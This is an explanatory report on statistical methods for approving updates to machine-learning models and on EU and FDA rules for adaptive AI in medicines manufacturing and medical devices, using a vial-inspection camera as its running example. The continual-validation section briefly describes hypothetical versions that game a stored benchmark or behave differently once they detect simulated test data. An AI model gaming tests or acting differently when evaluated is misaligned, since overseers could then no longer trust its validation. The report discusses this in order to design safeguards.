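Comparing updates only with the current version led to bio-creep, with about nine updates approved during the slow decline and a loss of about seven points on both measures. Comparing them only with the original avoided this but gave up earlier gains, because an update could be much worse than its predecessor and still beat the original. The careful policy did well in both cases. Its main drawback was delay. With growing data, a policy of approving every update at once averaged 92.2 per cent, nearly ten points more than the careful policy, because the developer's models kept improving.

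The guarantee applies to each window separately, so an expected 0.2 bad approvals per window still allows about two over 150 time points. With an unlimited window, the policy would use up its allowance and then approve almost nothing. Feng and colleagues conclude that no fully automatic policy of this kind can both control errors indefinitely and approve good updates quickly. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to the automatic policy.

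The policy also requires newly labelled cases at every time point, and it assumes that a version that is better now will still be better later. In one simulation, every proposal was worse than the current version on average but better at certain times. The policy approved some of these proposals, and sensitivity ended at 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for the original model. An update to a vial camera could pass in the same way if it made the camera worse at inspecting one supplier's glass while the line was using only another supplier's.

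### Approving updates while conditions change

Feng (2020), in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, addresses this weakness by letting the system abstain, at a fixed penalty, and by learning from experience how readily to approve updates. The method runs several approval strategies side by side, from approving everything to always abstaining. After each batch of labelled data, it multiplies each strategy's weight by exp(−λ × loss), where λ sets the speed of learning, and rescales the weights to sum to 1. With λ = 1.6 and two strategies whose losses are 0.1 and 0.3 on every batch, equal weights become 58 and 42 per cent after one batch, and 96 and 4 per cent after ten.

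With a suitable λ, the expected average loss over the whole period is at most the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin. If the vial manufacturer counts sending a vial to be weighed as a loss of 0.1 and sets the margin at 0.06, the expected average loss is at most 0.16. The proof holds even if conditions change in response to the model's own decisions, as long as they change by only a limited amount from one time point to the next.

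In four simulated settings, a version of the method with 12 strategies did at least as well as the best single strategy. Feng also tested the method on intensive-care records from 2009 to 2019. Each quarter, a simulated developer retrained a model that predicted deaths in hospital. A locked model's loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. The method kept the average loss at about 0.08, while blindly approving every update kept it at 0.075. Blind approval did better because the drift was slow and the retrained models were good, which nobody could have known at the start.

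A guarantee of average performance over years is of little use to a manufacturer responsible for each batch, because good months can offset a very bad one. The manufacturer also has to decide in advance how fast conditions can change. If a new glass supplier changed them faster than that, the guarantee would no longer apply.

### Choosing and judging on the same data

Reusing test data can make an update look like an improvement when it is not. Suppose engineers train 20 versions of the camera, each of which catches 95 per cent of underfilled vials in the long run, and test them all on the same 400 underfilled vials. If the versions make their errors independently, the best of them will appear to catch about 97 per cent. Engineers who pick that version and report its score will report a gain of about two percentage points, even though it is no better than the other versions.

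*BRIDGE* (Sunaryono, 2026) presents a gate for this situation. An accepted update counts as a false improvement if it fails to beat the current model on data not used in the decision. For most tasks, the gate has 1,800 labelled examples, which it divides into three parts of 600. It selects the best of up to 173 candidate updates using two parts and tests that candidate on the third, then repeats this so that each part is used once for testing, a method called cross-fitting.

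The gate then resamples the pooled results 20,000 times and calculates the gain each time. It accepts the update only if the fifth percentile of these gains is above the margin of 0.005, or half a percentage point. If the update passes, the gate chooses the final candidate using all 1,800 examples.

Sunaryono tested the gate on 11 datasets not used to develop it, with 100 decisions on each. The score combined precision and recall. The table shows how each safeguard affected the share of accepted updates that were false improvements.

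| Safeguards | False improvements (%) |
|---|---|
| None: accept any measured gain | 19.1 |
| Cross-fitting only | 10.8 |
| Margin only | 10.2 |
| Resampling only | 7.0 |
| Resampling and margin | 2.7 |
| All three | 1.1 |

The evidence for cross-fitting is weaker than the evidence for the gate as a whole. Resampling and a margin account for most of the reduction, and the final drop from 2.7 to 1.1 per cent, with cross-fitting added, could be chance. Updates with small measured gains are the main danger. Across five collections of tasks, 38 to 64 per cent of updates with a measured gain of half a point or less were false improvements, compared with at most 4 per cent of those with a measured gain of more than two points.

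The gate also rejects many good updates. Out of every 100 decisions, the full gate accepted only 24.9 updates that truly improved the score by more than the margin, compared with 59.5 under a rule that accepted any measured gain. Setting aside part of the data only for judging gave similarly few false improvements, 1.3 or 3.2 per cent depending on the split, but accepted even fewer good updates.

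An update that passes the gate can still have effects that the chosen score doesn't show. On 12 sets of clinical data, none of the 1,199 updates that the gate accepted was a false improvement. But the score counted one detected case as worth four false alarms, and the updates raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000.

The results describe the share of bad updates among many separate decisions, so they do not guarantee that any particular update is good. The formal upper limit of 3.56 per cent applies only to a population of artificial tasks. Each trial judged a single update on data from the same source, so the experiments do not show what happens when engineers send a long series of updates through the gate with the same 1,800 examples, or when conditions drift.

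### Continual validation

*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (Sun, Zeng and Wang, 2026) presents continual validation, a method for AI agents that analyse data to answer a yes-or-no question. One such question is whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body in the same way as a reference drug (bioequivalence). The method limits the false-positive rate, which is the chance of answering yes when the truth is no. For the vial camera, the equivalent error is passing an underfilled vial. The guarantee covers a system's whole life, however many updates it receives and whoever proposes them.

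The tester chooses a limit α for the false-positive rate, here 5 per cent, and a lifetime risk δ, here 0.5 per cent. Each version must meet a slightly stricter limit, α′ = (α − δ)/(1 − δ), or about 4.52 per cent. The tester also needs a reference analysis, usually a standard statistical procedure whose error rate has a known upper bound. The system starts with this procedure if its bound is within the stricter limit, and otherwise leaves every decision to a person. Each proposed update r then goes through these steps:

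1. The tester freezes the new version, including its model, instructions, tools and memory.
2. The tester fixes the scenarios and the number of simulated datasets for each. A scenario is a way of generating data for which the correct answer is no.
3. A computer generates new datasets and runs both the new version and the reference analysis on them.
4. The tester calculates an upper confidence bound on the new version's false-positive rate in each scenario.
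5. The new version goes into use only if every bound is at or below 4.52 per cent. Otherwise the current version stays.

The tester calculates the bound in two ways and uses the smaller result. The direct bound comes from counting the new version's false positives. The paired bound starts from b, the known bound for the reference analysis, then adds an upper bound on how often only the new version gives a positive result and subtracts a lower bound on how often only the reference does. For a small change, the paired bound needs far fewer simulations because it has to measure only the cases where their results differ.

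The bounds can be wrong by chance, so the method gives each update its own share of the lifetime risk:

δ(r) = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²)

Here δ₀, which is 0.1 per cent in the experiments, allows for possible errors in the bounds on the reference analysis. The shares of all possible updates add up to exactly δ − δ₀, or 0.4 per cent, because the infinite sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. The first update gets 0.243 per cent and the tenth gets 0.0024 per cent. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so the probability of ever approving a version that exceeds the stricter limit in a tested scenario is at most 0.5 per cent.

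An update uses up its share even if it fails, because otherwise a developer could keep resubmitting a bad version until it passed by chance. The shares do not have to be divided among scenarios, because a bad version exceeds the limit in at least one scenario and can pass overall only if it passes that one by chance.

Each version must be tested on new datasets generated after it is frozen, so that it cannot be tailored to them. Sun and colleagues describe a version that gives the reference's answer on every dataset in a stored benchmark and returns a positive result for everything else. It would pass the benchmark whenever the reference would, yet its false-positive rate on new data could be 100 per cent. In real use, the system may also analyse each study only once, because a developer who reran it until it returned a positive result would be using a different procedure with a higher error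 rate.

In two experiments, the language model Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. The system in the first experiment judged bioequivalence. The system in the second decided whether an online shop should launch a new feature after a controlled trial, or A/B test. Sun and colleagues ran each release rule 20 times. The table shows the share of runs that released at least one version with a false-positive rate above 5 per cent.

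| Release rule | Bioequivalence (%) | A/B tests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Release every update | 100 | 60 |
| Release if it finds more true effects | 100 | 95 |
| Test on a fixed benchmark | 20 | 0 |
| Choose from options tested in advance | 0 | 0 |
| Continual validation | 0 | 0 |

When every update went into use, false-positive rates reached 9.8 per cent for bioequivalence and 18.3 per cent for A/B tests. Continual validation kept them at or below 4.5 and 4.4 per cent. It also kept most of the benefit of updating, as its final versions had 82 and 96 per cent of the statistical power (the ability to detect true effects) that a developer who knew every version's error rate could have reached. Choosing from options tested in advance was equally safe but reached only 52 and 80 per cent, because it could not use new rules the developer invented.

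In one run the developer proposed checking the A/B data every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 17 per cent, and the update failed. The developer then wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence, and the false-positive rate fell to 4.3 per cent. On A/B tests, the fixed benchmark did slightly better than continual validation, with 98 per cent of the attainable power, because its scenarios happened to expose every harmful update. Its scenarios for bioequivalence missed some harmful updates.

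### How much evidence each update needs

The cheapest case is an update that never says yes where the reference says no. Assume, as in the A/B experiment, that the reference has a false-positive rate of at most 4.0 per cent. The gap γ between that and the stricter limit is then 0.0052. Such an update is certain to pass if the number of simulated datasets per scenario, m, satisfies

m ≥ ln(4/δ(r)) / −ln(1 − γ)

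For the first update, this gives 1,414 datasets. For the tenth, δ(r) is 100 times smaller, but m rises only to 2,293 because it depends on the logarithm of δ(r). Even the thousandth update needs only 4,050. The method can therefore cover an unlimited series of updates, which Feng and colleagues' policy could not do without becoming very slow. Their tests use real patients, who are much harder to obtain than simulated data.

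An update that may change decisions in either direction needs more. If its true false-positive rate is 4.0 per cent in every scenario, the paper's general formula gives a sufficient number:

m ≥ (8α′/γ²) × ln max(2/δ(r), J/ζ)

J is the number of scenarios and ζ is the accepted chance of refusing a good update. With 20 scenarios and a 10 per cent chance, the formula gives about 89,000 datasets per scenario for the first update and 150,000 for the tenth. The formula is cautious. An exact calculation for the first update and a single scenario gives 28,008 datasets. A version whose error rate is almost exactly at the limit will nearly always fail, however many simulations the tester runs.

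Simulated images of vials may not be realistic enough for this purpose, so the vial manufacturer would probably have to fill real ones. The same risk budget works for the earlier test of a 0.1 per cent miss rate, which required 2,995 underfilled vials without a miss for 95 per cent confidence. If the 5 per cent risk has to cover all future updates, the first test requires 3,492 vials and the tenth requires 8,095, with new vials for each test.

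A manufacturer that commits to no more than ten updates can use fewer vials by dividing the risk equally among them. Each test then takes 5,296 vials, so ten tests take about 53,000, compared with about 65,000 under the open-ended budget. If the manufacturer retrains every six months, ten updates last five years.

### Scenarios that nobody tested

Continual validation guarantees nothing about scenarios outside the tested set. Sun and colleagues describe a version that would pass because it copies the reference at every sample size used in the scenarios, even though it returns "yes" at every other size. An update that uses a new kind of information is risky for the same reason, so the tester has to add scenarios in which that information varies.

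Drawing extra scenarios at random after the version is frozen partly remedies this. With 580 random scenarios for the first update and slightly more for each later one, every approved version stays within the limit on all but 1 per cent of the range the scenarios are drawn from. This adds 0.5 percentage points to the lifetime risk. Even in the least demanding case, 580 scenarios with 1,414 datasets each require about 820,000 runs for one update.

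In the bioequivalence experiment, Sun and colleagues checked the released versions on 690 scenarios that no release rule had used. The false-positive rate was at or below 5 per cent in at least 666 of them. It rose above 5 per cent only when volunteers' decisions to drop out depended on how they responded to the drug, and it never exceeded 5.8 per cent. These results are reassuring, but a person still chooses the range from which the random scenarios come. If the vial manufacturer draws 580 combinations of lamp brightness, vial position and known types of glass, none will include a type of glass that nobody listed.

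The proof also assumes that the system cannot distinguish simulated studies from real ones. Simulations that resample real patients can contain the same person twice, and a system that detected the duplicate could behave differently during the test.

### When updates come faster than evidence

All these methods test a version that stays fixed during the test. If a camera adjusts itself after every vial on a line that fills 100,000 vials a day, it produces a new version about once a second. When an agent remembers each study, Sun and colleagues treat it as a new version after every study. They require its memory to stay frozen between approved updates, which in effect turns a self-evolving system into a versioned adaptive one.

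More frequent proposals also make each test harder to pass under Feng and colleagues' policy. If an allowance of 0.2 is spread over 15 time points with one proposal at each, each test can use an error level of about 1.3 per cent. With ten proposals at each time point, the level falls to about 0.13 per cent. Each test then needs more labelled cases to detect the same improvement, but the line produces labels at the same rate however often engineers retrain.

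Some changes need no new test because logic alone limits the harm they can do. Sun and colleagues prove that a system cannot have a higher false-positive rate than an already validated one if it returns a positive result only when the validated one does too. The vial manufacturer could keep its validated locked camera and add a self-adjusting one that can only reject additional vials. However the second camera changes, the pair never passes an underfilled vial that the locked camera alone would have stopped. This holds even for untested types of glass, although the locked camera may itself miss more underfilled vials on such glass. The second camera cannot pass good vials that the locked camera rejects, so if a new lamp makes the locked camera reject too many, the manufacturer still has to retrain the locked camera.

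Another option is to limit self-adjustment to a fixed range and test the most lenient setting in that range. Sun and colleagues apply this reasoning to agents that choose among a fixed set of analyses. The most lenient rule gives a positive result whenever any of the analyses would. If that rule passes the test, so does every way of choosing among the analyses, and the developer can even replace the language model without a new test.

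The vial camera could be allowed to shift its readings by up to 0.05 mL in either direction. Because the most lenient setting adds 0.05 mL to every reading, the manufacturer would have to raise the passing threshold from 9.85 mL to 9.90 mL to keep the protection of the earlier abstaining camera. With no shift in effect, about 8 per cent of correctly filled vials would then need weighing instead of 1.7 per cent, or about 6,000 more a day. The limit on shifts would ensure that a worn pump could cause the self-adjustment to be wrong by at most 0.05 mL.

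## Frozen models and managed change in medicines manufacturing

An update gate is useful to the vial manufacturer only if regulators let the camera's model change. In July 2025 European regulators proposed that companies should not use self-evolving models for critical tasks in medicines factories. The FDA, in draft guidance published six months earlier, expects some models to change themselves and relies on the company's quality system to control the changes. Both texts are still drafts.

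### What draft Annex 22 would allow

Companies that make medicines for the EU follow a guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), whose annexes cover particular subjects. Inspectors working with the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote a new annex on AI together with PIC/S, an international group of GMP inspectorates. The European Commission says the annex is meant to support innovation and harmonise the rules.

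PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* applies to trained models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The model must be static, meaning that its parameters stay fixed during use, and deterministic, meaning that identical inputs always produce identical outputs. Companies should not use any generative AI in these applications. For other work, they may use a language model if a qualified person is responsible for ensuring that its outputs are suitable.

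The vial camera is a critical application because its decisions directly affect which vials leave the factory. A locked, deterministic camera is acceptable, even if engineers retrain it every six months, because each version is static while it runs and change control covers the switch between versions. The camera with the moving reference is not acceptable, however well it performs.

Some designs are harder to classify. A camera that corrects its readings every hour against a sealed vial of known volume has fixed parameters, but the same image can give different readings an hour apart. An inspector might see this as ordinary calibration, like zeroing a balance, or as adaptation to new data. A camera that uses randomised smoothing adds random noise to make its answers more stable, and it would qualify only if it used the same noise every time. The classification of the language model that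 labels operators' notes depends on whether closing a report about a leaking nozzle has a "direct" impact on quality, and the draft does not define "direct".

### The clauses applied to the vial camera

Before acceptance testing, an expert in the process must approve a description of the model's inputs, including all common and rare variations. For the camera, this would cover the range of lamp brightness, the types of glass, the position of the vial, and oddities such as foam or droplets above the liquid line. The description will always miss some rare variations.

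The manufacturer then divides the inputs into subgroups where relevant, for instance by site, equipment, material, or the type and severity of a defect. The test data must include every subgroup, with enough examples of each for "adequate statistical confidence". The draft gives no figure, so the manufacturer has to choose the number of vials and justify it.

To keep test data independent, the company has to store them in one access-controlled place, with no copies elsewhere and a log of who opened or changed them. Employees who have had access to the test data should not help to train the same model. If a company is too small to separate these roles, they may do so only in a pair with a colleague who has not had access. A vial that developers photographed for training should not normally appear in the final test, even in a new photograph, because the model might recognise a scratch on the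 glass.

The company must record how many times it has used each set of test data, but the draft sets no limit. Developers could therefore test successive versions of the camera on the same vials for years, learning a little more about those vials from each pass or failure. The draft also discourages artificially generated test data and would require a company to justify its use fully. Continual validation, the method from the last section, tests each update on newly simulated data, so a vial manufacturer that wanted to use it would probably have to fill real vials instead.

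A clause headed "No decrease" requires a model's acceptance criteria to be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces. If people now inspect the vials, the manufacturer must first measure what share of underfilled vials they miss. Suppose the inspectors and the camera each miss 3 per cent. The manufacturer would need about 3,600 underfilled vials for the inspectors and another 3,600 for the camera to have an 80 per cent chance of showing, with 95 per cent confidence, that the camera's miss rate is no more than one percentage point higher. Testing both on the same vials could reduce the number needed.

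The clause is unclear about later versions. If the "process it replaces" is the previous version of the camera, and the manufacturer allows a small margin for chance, each update could be slightly worse than the last and still pass, a problem known as bio-creep. If the human inspectors' result were kept as a permanent minimum, updates could lose the camera's gains over the inspectors but could not fall below the inspectors' result.

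During testing, the system should record which features of an image contributed to each decision, for example as a heat map. Someone has to review these records before the company approves the results. The review could reveal that a camera classifies vials by their background instead of the liquid line. The system should also log its confidence in each answer, and the company should consider having it return "undecided" when confidence is very low. The camera that sends vials near the limit to be weighed already does something similar.

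Once the camera is running, change control covers the model, the system around it, the process and the physical objects it inspects. New glass, a new lamp or a higher minimum fill would each require the manufacturer to decide whether to retest, and to justify any decision not to. The manufacturer must also regularly monitor the camera's performance and check, using defined measures of drift, that its inputs are still within the approved range.

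A company may test a model less if a person makes the final decision. It must then monitor that person's training and consistency and keep records, and it may also need someone to review every output. Bhandari, the consultant who wrote for Pharmaceutical Online, considers the monitoring harder, because most teams have more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently. Reviewing every output would be impractical for the vial camera, because checking 100,000 vials a day at three seconds per image would take 83 hours of work.

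### The case for excluding self-evolving models

The draft does not explain the exclusion, but its other clauses make little sense for a model that keeps changing. Test results apply only to the version tested. The company must also be able to detect unauthorised changes to the model, which is difficult if authorised changes happen after every vial. The known underfilled vials that the company runs past the camera at the start of each shift would also stop being independent tests if the model learned from them.

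A self-evolving camera would also make complaints harder to investigate. If a hospital complains about a short vial six months after it left the factory, a manufacturer using a locked camera can run the stored image through the same model again. With a self-evolving camera, the manufacturer would first have to reconstruct the model as it was when it inspected the vial. That is possible if the updates are deterministic and the company has kept the starting parameters and every later input in order, but few quality departments are likely to have planned for it.

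The exclusion would probably disrupt little now. *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a 2026 paper from IFPMA, a trade body for research-based drug companies, acknowledges that most current manufacturing applications use locked algorithms and that GMP typically assumes their use.

It is harder to justify excluding every probabilistic model, because a deterministic output is easier to reproduce but not necessarily correct.

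### Objections from industry

On the last day of the consultation, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) asked the regulators to allow dynamic and probabilistic models, including language models, in critical applications if a company has rigorously evaluated them and justified their use on the basis of risk. It proposed that the annex set out what regulators expect of such models instead of excluding them.

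ISPE's best argument is for replacing the division into critical and non-critical applications with a graduated scheme such as the FDA's. It cites two documents from ICH, the international council in which drug regulators and industry agree on common guidelines. ICH Q9, the guideline on quality risk management, treats risk as a matter of degree, and the other document sorts models into three levels by their impact on product quality. In the vial camera example, weighing samples from every batch lowers the camera's risk rating under the FDA's draft, but would probably leave it in the critical category under Annex 22. A self-adjusting camera would then be excluded despite the weighing.

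ISPE also warned that companies may interpret "critical" too cautiously because the draft does not define a direct impact. Inspectors, it added, may take testing the "full sample space" to mean testing every possible input. It suggested replacing routine human review of outputs with automatic monitoring that alerts experts to anything unusual. That would save the 83 hours a day, but companies would also have to validate the monitor.

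Proposals for validating the excluded models are less detailed. ISPE mentions "appropriately self-validating models" without describing how a model would validate itself. For generative AI, it recommends measures such as relevance, coherence and the Brier score, which measures how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. A language model can give a relevant and coherent reason for closing a report about a leaking nozzle and still be wrong, so the manufacturer would still have to count errors on tasks that have a correct answer.

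IFPMA calls the draft very prescriptive and restrictive. It is particularly concerned because it sees EU annexes as regulation, not just guidance, and because other countries might adopt this one through PIC/S. Its suggestion for models that learn by themselves is more concrete than ISPE's. A company and the regulator would agree in advance on a plan that states the performance an updated algorithm must reach. The tool for doing this already exists for other changes to approved medicines. Such a plan suits a model that changes in steps, but it wouldn't be enough on its own for a model that changes after every vial, because nobody can test each version before it is used.

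### The EMA's reconsideration

The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. According to the EMA's notes (2026) from a meeting on 4 February 2026, industry associations asked for more flexibility, including being able to use language models in critical applications. The regulators replied that they were listening and had no position yet. They expected to publish the final annex by the end of 2026.

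The agency then sought more evidence. *Good manufacturing practice*, EMA's page for an expert workshop on the annex, reports that the consultation suggested support for potentially enabling generative AI in medicines manufacturing, and that the agency was still considering the implications. Experts gave their views in an open session on 30 June 2026, and the group drafting the annex met privately the next day to review them.

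The discussion had moved far enough that the EMA asked the experts how Annex 22 could accommodate adaptive and probabilistic models, and what "validation paradigm" would suit adaptive ones. It also asked how guardrails, which are controls around a model that block or catch bad outputs, can remain effective when the model changes. Other questions raised possible reasons to keep some of the exclusion. The agency asked whether, for some critical decisions, no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough, and whether controlling a model could require disproportionate effort.

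According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), speakers from industry bodies were to present all six topics, although the agency had also invited academics and other regulators. The longest presentation, 75 minutes by ISPE's Martin Heitmann, was on validation and life cycle management. The workshop was therefore a good opportunity to collect industry's proposals, but the agenda left less time for people with no stake in using the models.

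Publication of the annex has been delayed, and EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a meeting of its data steering group on 16 June, give early 2027 as the planned date. The group also wanted the annex to fit with forthcoming general guidance on good machine learning practice. Pharmaceutical Online still described the annex as a consultation draft on 4 November 2026. Neither the final text nor the report the EMA expected from the workshop appears to have been published by early December.

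### Managed change under the FDA's draft

The FDA uses "life cycle maintenance" to mean planned work to keep a model suitable for its context of use as the model changes, whether deliberately or not. Its main example is manufacturing, where a model may run for as long as the factory makes the drug. The company does this work within its pharmaceutical quality system, the subject of another international guideline, ICH Q10.

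The company has to evaluate changes including new production data, manual corrections and changes the model makes to itself. It judges each change by how risky the model is and how much the change affects the model's performance. A larger effect may require the company to repeat part of the original assessment, including retraining and retesting.

The company must also report to the FDA any change that affects the model's performance. How it reports the change depends on the effects on the model's performance and the drug's quality. US rules generally require advance approval for major changes to an approved drug's manufacture, a notice for moderate ones and an entry in an annual report for minor ones.

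The company should keep a detailed plan at the factory that lists the model's performance measures, how often it will check them, and what triggers retesting. If the model is specific to a product or process, the company's application to sell the drug should include a summary of the plan. The FDA ties the frequency of checks to risk and does not prescribe a fixed schedule.

The vial manufacturer could calculate how many misses should trigger a retest. Suppose it runs 50 known underfilled vials past the camera in each of three shifts a day, and the camera normally misses 0.1 per cent of them. If a single miss triggered a retest, a false alarm would occur about once a week. If the trigger were two misses in a day, a false alarm would occur about every 100 days. The two-miss trigger would still be almost certain to detect a rise in the miss rate to 5 per cent within a day, but it would have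 only a 44 per cent chance each day of detecting a rise to 1 per cent. To detect smaller changes quickly, the manufacturer would have to use more vials or add a control chart.

A company can also use ICH Q12, a guideline on managing changes to approved medicines. Under Q12, the company and the regulator agree on established conditions, which are the parts of an application that the company may not change without reporting the change. The FDA's draft allows a company to propose elements of a model as established conditions, along with a plan for changing them. The company and the FDA can then agree in advance which changes the company may make without sending anything to the agency first.

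For the vial camera, the established conditions might include the limit on the miss rate, the passing threshold, and the range of lamp brightness. The manufacturer could propose to leave the model's individual parameters out of these conditions. It could then install a retrained version that met the agreed criteria without waiting for approval, but if it lowered the passing threshold, it would have to report the change.

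### Where the approaches differ

| | Draft Annex 22 | FDA draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Model that changes itself in a critical use | Excluded | Possible, if the company identifies and evaluates the changes |
| Different outputs for identical inputs | Excluded in critical uses | Not excluded; repeat tests can help to measure the uncertainty |
| What determines the evidence needed | Whether the use is critical, then risk | Model influence and decision consequence |
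| Minimum performance | At least that of the process replaced | No general minimum; stricter criteria for higher risk |
| Reporting a change to the regulator | No clause | Required if it affects performance, under existing rules |

The two drafts lead to much the same work for a camera whose model is locked or is retrained by engineers every six months. Under both, the manufacturer would define the camera's use, test it on independent data, monitor it and evaluate each change. The European draft is more specific about how to keep test data separate, and the FDA's about which changes the manufacturer must report.

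They differ most over a camera that changes itself, though even here the FDA's draft offers less than it first appears to. Under the draft, companies should identify and evaluate model-directed changes, but it does not explain how to do so when a model changes 100,000 times a day. No quality department could assess each change separately, so the manufacturer would have to persuade the agency to accept an assessment of the update rule and its limits instead.

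The ten principles that the FDA and the EMA jointly published in January 2026 leave the matter open. They take the same risk-based approach as the FDA's draft, as the list in EIN Presswire's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* shows. A Russian trade report, Pharmapractice's *Регуляторы США и ЕС согласовали правила применения ИИ в разработке лекарств*, says that they cover manufacturing and provide for periodic re-evaluation as data and conditions change. However, IFPMA notes that they do not address manufacturing specifically, and a Polish legal article, Infor.pl's *10 zasad dobrych praktyk stosowania AI do tworzenia leków*, describes them as a non-binding framework.

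The principles do give ISPE and others an argument for changing the annex. If the amount of evidence should depend on the risk in a given context of use, a blanket exclusion by type of model needs a special justification. The agencies are also preparing a shared glossary of about 50 terms. It was expected in the last quarter of 2026, according to notes from a June meeting with industry (EMA, 2026). The glossary could remove some confusion, since "validation" in Annex 22 sometimes means testing a system for its intended use and sometimes tuning a model.

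### Evidence for a self-evolving camera

Under Annex 22 as drafted, a manufacturer could not use a self-evolving model to decide which vials pass, however much evidence supported it. The manufacturer could freeze the model and update it in tested steps, or use the self-evolving model for a less important task. For example, it might warn the maintenance team that a pump seems to be wearing out, while a camera with a frozen model inspected the vials.

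If the final annex allows adaptive models with guardrails, the EMA's questions suggest what a company would have to provide. The agency asked whether validation data, stress tests and failure analyses could show that a guardrail is reliable, and how a company would keep it validated over time. The camera from the last section, which can shift its readings by no more than 0.05 mL, could meet such a requirement because the limit would be in separate, locked software that would work the same way however the camera adjusted itself.

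The manufacturer would test the camera at its most lenient shift, so that the result covers every permitted shift. In a stress test, engineers could simulate a worn pump, a faulty balance and a sudden change of lamp, and confirm that the shift never exceeded 0.05 mL. They would also have to show what happens at that limit. For instance, the line might stop, or the camera might return to its original setting and alert an operator.

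The same evidence could be the core of a proposal to the FDA. The manufacturer would add its monitoring plan, exclude the known underfilled vials from the data the camera learns from, and record the shift applied to each vial so that investigators could reproduce any decision. It could propose the 0.05 mL limit as an established condition. The camera could then adjust itself within the limit, but the manufacturer would have to report any plan to widen it. The FDA has not said that it would accept this arrangement. It strongly encourages companies to discuss AI in manufacturing with its Emerging Technology Program, or with the equivalent team for biological products, before they apply.

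A camera that retrains its whole neural network after every vial would be much harder to justify to either agency, because it has no single most lenient setting to test. The manufacturer would have to pair it with a locked camera that must also approve every vial, and would then validate the locked camera.

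## Changes approved in advance for medical devices

US law lets makers of medical devices get approval for future changes in advance. A maker describes the changes when it applies to sell a device, and the FDA can authorise them along with the device. A typical candidate is software that warns intensive-care staff when a patient's condition is becoming unstable. The law does not cover the vial camera, which is factory equipment.

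### The law and the guidance

A device maker normally needs the FDA's permission for each change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which Congress added in December 2022, lets a maker change a device without a new application if the change is consistent with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) that the FDA has authorised. The FDA can require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and notification if the device does not work as intended. In a webinar, *Final Guidance* (2025), FDA staff stressed that plans are optional and that the section applies to all types of device, with or without AI.

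A plan can accompany three kinds of application. The riskiest devices need premarket approval. For most AI devices, the maker instead files a 510(k) notification, which must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for low- or moderate-risk devices that have no predicate.

The FDA's current guidance for AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), recommends that a plan have three parts. The description of modifications lists the planned changes. The modification protocol explains how the maker will develop, test and release them. The impact assessment weighs their benefits and risks. The guidance also contains a flowchart for deciding when a change needs a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

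The December 2024 version of the guidance has the same three parts. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes, each linked to its own test. Suitable changes include retraining a model on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving results for a particular group of patients. The device must keep its intended use. The impact assessment should cover each change separately, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect.

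Makers should compare each new version with both the original device and the most recent version. The comparison with the original protects against bio-creep.

### Updates that software makes by itself

The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically, which the FDA also calls "continuous learning". These changes involve no human input, review or decision, so this category corresponds to self-evolving models. A plan has to state which changes are automatic and how often the maker expects them, which can range from once a year or less to continuous adaptation during use.

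In the December 2024 version, the agency says only that it "will consider" plans with automatic changes. It notes that devices that change automatically have "an additional degree of complexity". It suggests that makers "clearly establish boundaries or guardrails that define the range of automatic updates", and recommends that they discuss such updates with the agency before applying.

Changes can also be local, so the same product behaves differently in different hospitals or for different patients. The maker must explain which local conditions justify a change. Local changes also make testing harder, because a good result for one hospital's version does not show that another hospital's version works.

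### One change from proposal to release

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is intensive-care software that reads signals such as heart rhythm, blood pressure and blood oxygen, and sounds an alarm when it detects the onset of instability. The maker wants to retrain the model on more data to reduce false alarms. Under the plan, the retrained model must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and the share of real episodes it detects must stay within a fixed margin of the original's.

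The FDA uses letters in place of numbers, so suppose the original detects 90 per cent of episodes and the margin is 3 percentage points. The maker collects data as the protocol requires, keeps the test data away from the developers, and retrains the model. The maker then runs both versions on 1,000 recorded episodes. The original detects 900, including 30 that the new version misses. The new version detects 893, including 23 that the original misses.

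The measured loss is 0.7 points, and the maker can say with 95 per cent confidence that the true loss is less than about 1.9 points, which is within the margin. If false alarms have also fallen significantly, the maker updates the labelling, informs users, records the change in its quality system and releases the new version. It does not need to send the FDA a new application.

With only 200 episodes and the same proportions, the upper limit on the loss would be about 3.4 points and the new version would fail. The protocol should commit the maker to recording such a failure and not releasing the change. The maker may repeat the test only if an investigation finds that the cause, perhaps a corrupted data file, was unrelated to the plan.

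The FDA needs to interpret this exception strictly, because every repeat gives a bad version another chance to pass by luck. The guidance also doesn't limit how many retrained versions a maker can test, although in it the FDA asks how the maker will avoid learning too much from reused test data. A statistical update gate of the kind described earlier could fill this gap.

In another version of the FDA's example, the maker finds that the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins. The maker would need a new application to add this claim, because the plan did not mention prediction or any way of testing it.

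A change can also fall outside the plan because of how the maker carries it out. In another example, a company retrains software that recommends ventilator settings for a group of patients named in its plan, but has to use a different reference standard (the method for establishing the correct answer) from the one in the protocol. The company needs a new application even though the plan listed the change.

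If a maker departs from its plan, its device may be classed as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize such a device or seek a court order. But a maker does not have to make every planned change, and it can still submit an ordinary application for any of them.

### A real update

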